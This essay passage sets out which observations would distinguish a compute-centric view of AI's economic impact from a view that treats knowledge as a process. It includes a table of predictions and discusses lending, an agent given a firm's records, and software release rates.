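Many of the results people argue about should not change anyone's mind. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor were surprised that so many readers moved towards their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. The view concerns how people adopt a technology, so a single model, whether weak or brilliant, is little evidence for or against it. They also admitted that opposed worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. It is therefore useful to say in advance which observations would count as evidence.

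| What to watch | Favours the compute-centric view | Favours the knowledge-as-process view |
|---|---|---|
| Finished software compared with code written | Releases catch up as tools improve | Releases lag even in new firms built around AI |
| An agent given an old firm's complete records | It soon works as well as an experienced employee | It needs months on the job, and larger models need just as long |
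| Models trained with little contact with a trade | They match models that have worked in it | Models that have worked in the trade keep their lead |
| Forecasts of demand for unfamiliar products | They improve until firms run few trials | They stay poor, and firms run more trials |
| The order in which trades change | Work that needs less compute changes first | Work with quick, cheap feedback changes first |
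| Profits of firms that adopted agents early | They rise whenever a better model comes out | They rise with years of use |

None of these observations would be decisive alone. Code is both easy for models and quick to test, for example, so both views predict that programming will change early. Lending is more informative because a model may need little compute to assess a five-year loan, but the feedback takes five years. If AI lenders learned within months to judge a new kind of business well, that would support the compute-centric view.

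The test with the old firm's records would be especially useful because it separates a system's general ability from its knowledge of one place. Researchers would give models of several sizes the same records and compare their performance with that of people who had worked at the firm for years, including on some jobs that depend on things nobody wrote down. If the gap between the models and the experienced staff shrank steadily as the models grew, compute could replace much of that experience. If all the models fell short by about the same amount on the same jobs, a bigger model would probably not help, and the firm would do better to put a model to work and give it time to gain experience there.

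The software figures are easier to update because Demirer and colleagues' method needs only existing data. The slow share was about 66% for the first tools and 60% after agents were added. If it falls to 30% with the next generation, faster coding could multiply releases by at most about 3.3, up from 1.7. If it is still near 60% after teams have had several years to reorganise, forecasters should stop treating it as a delay.
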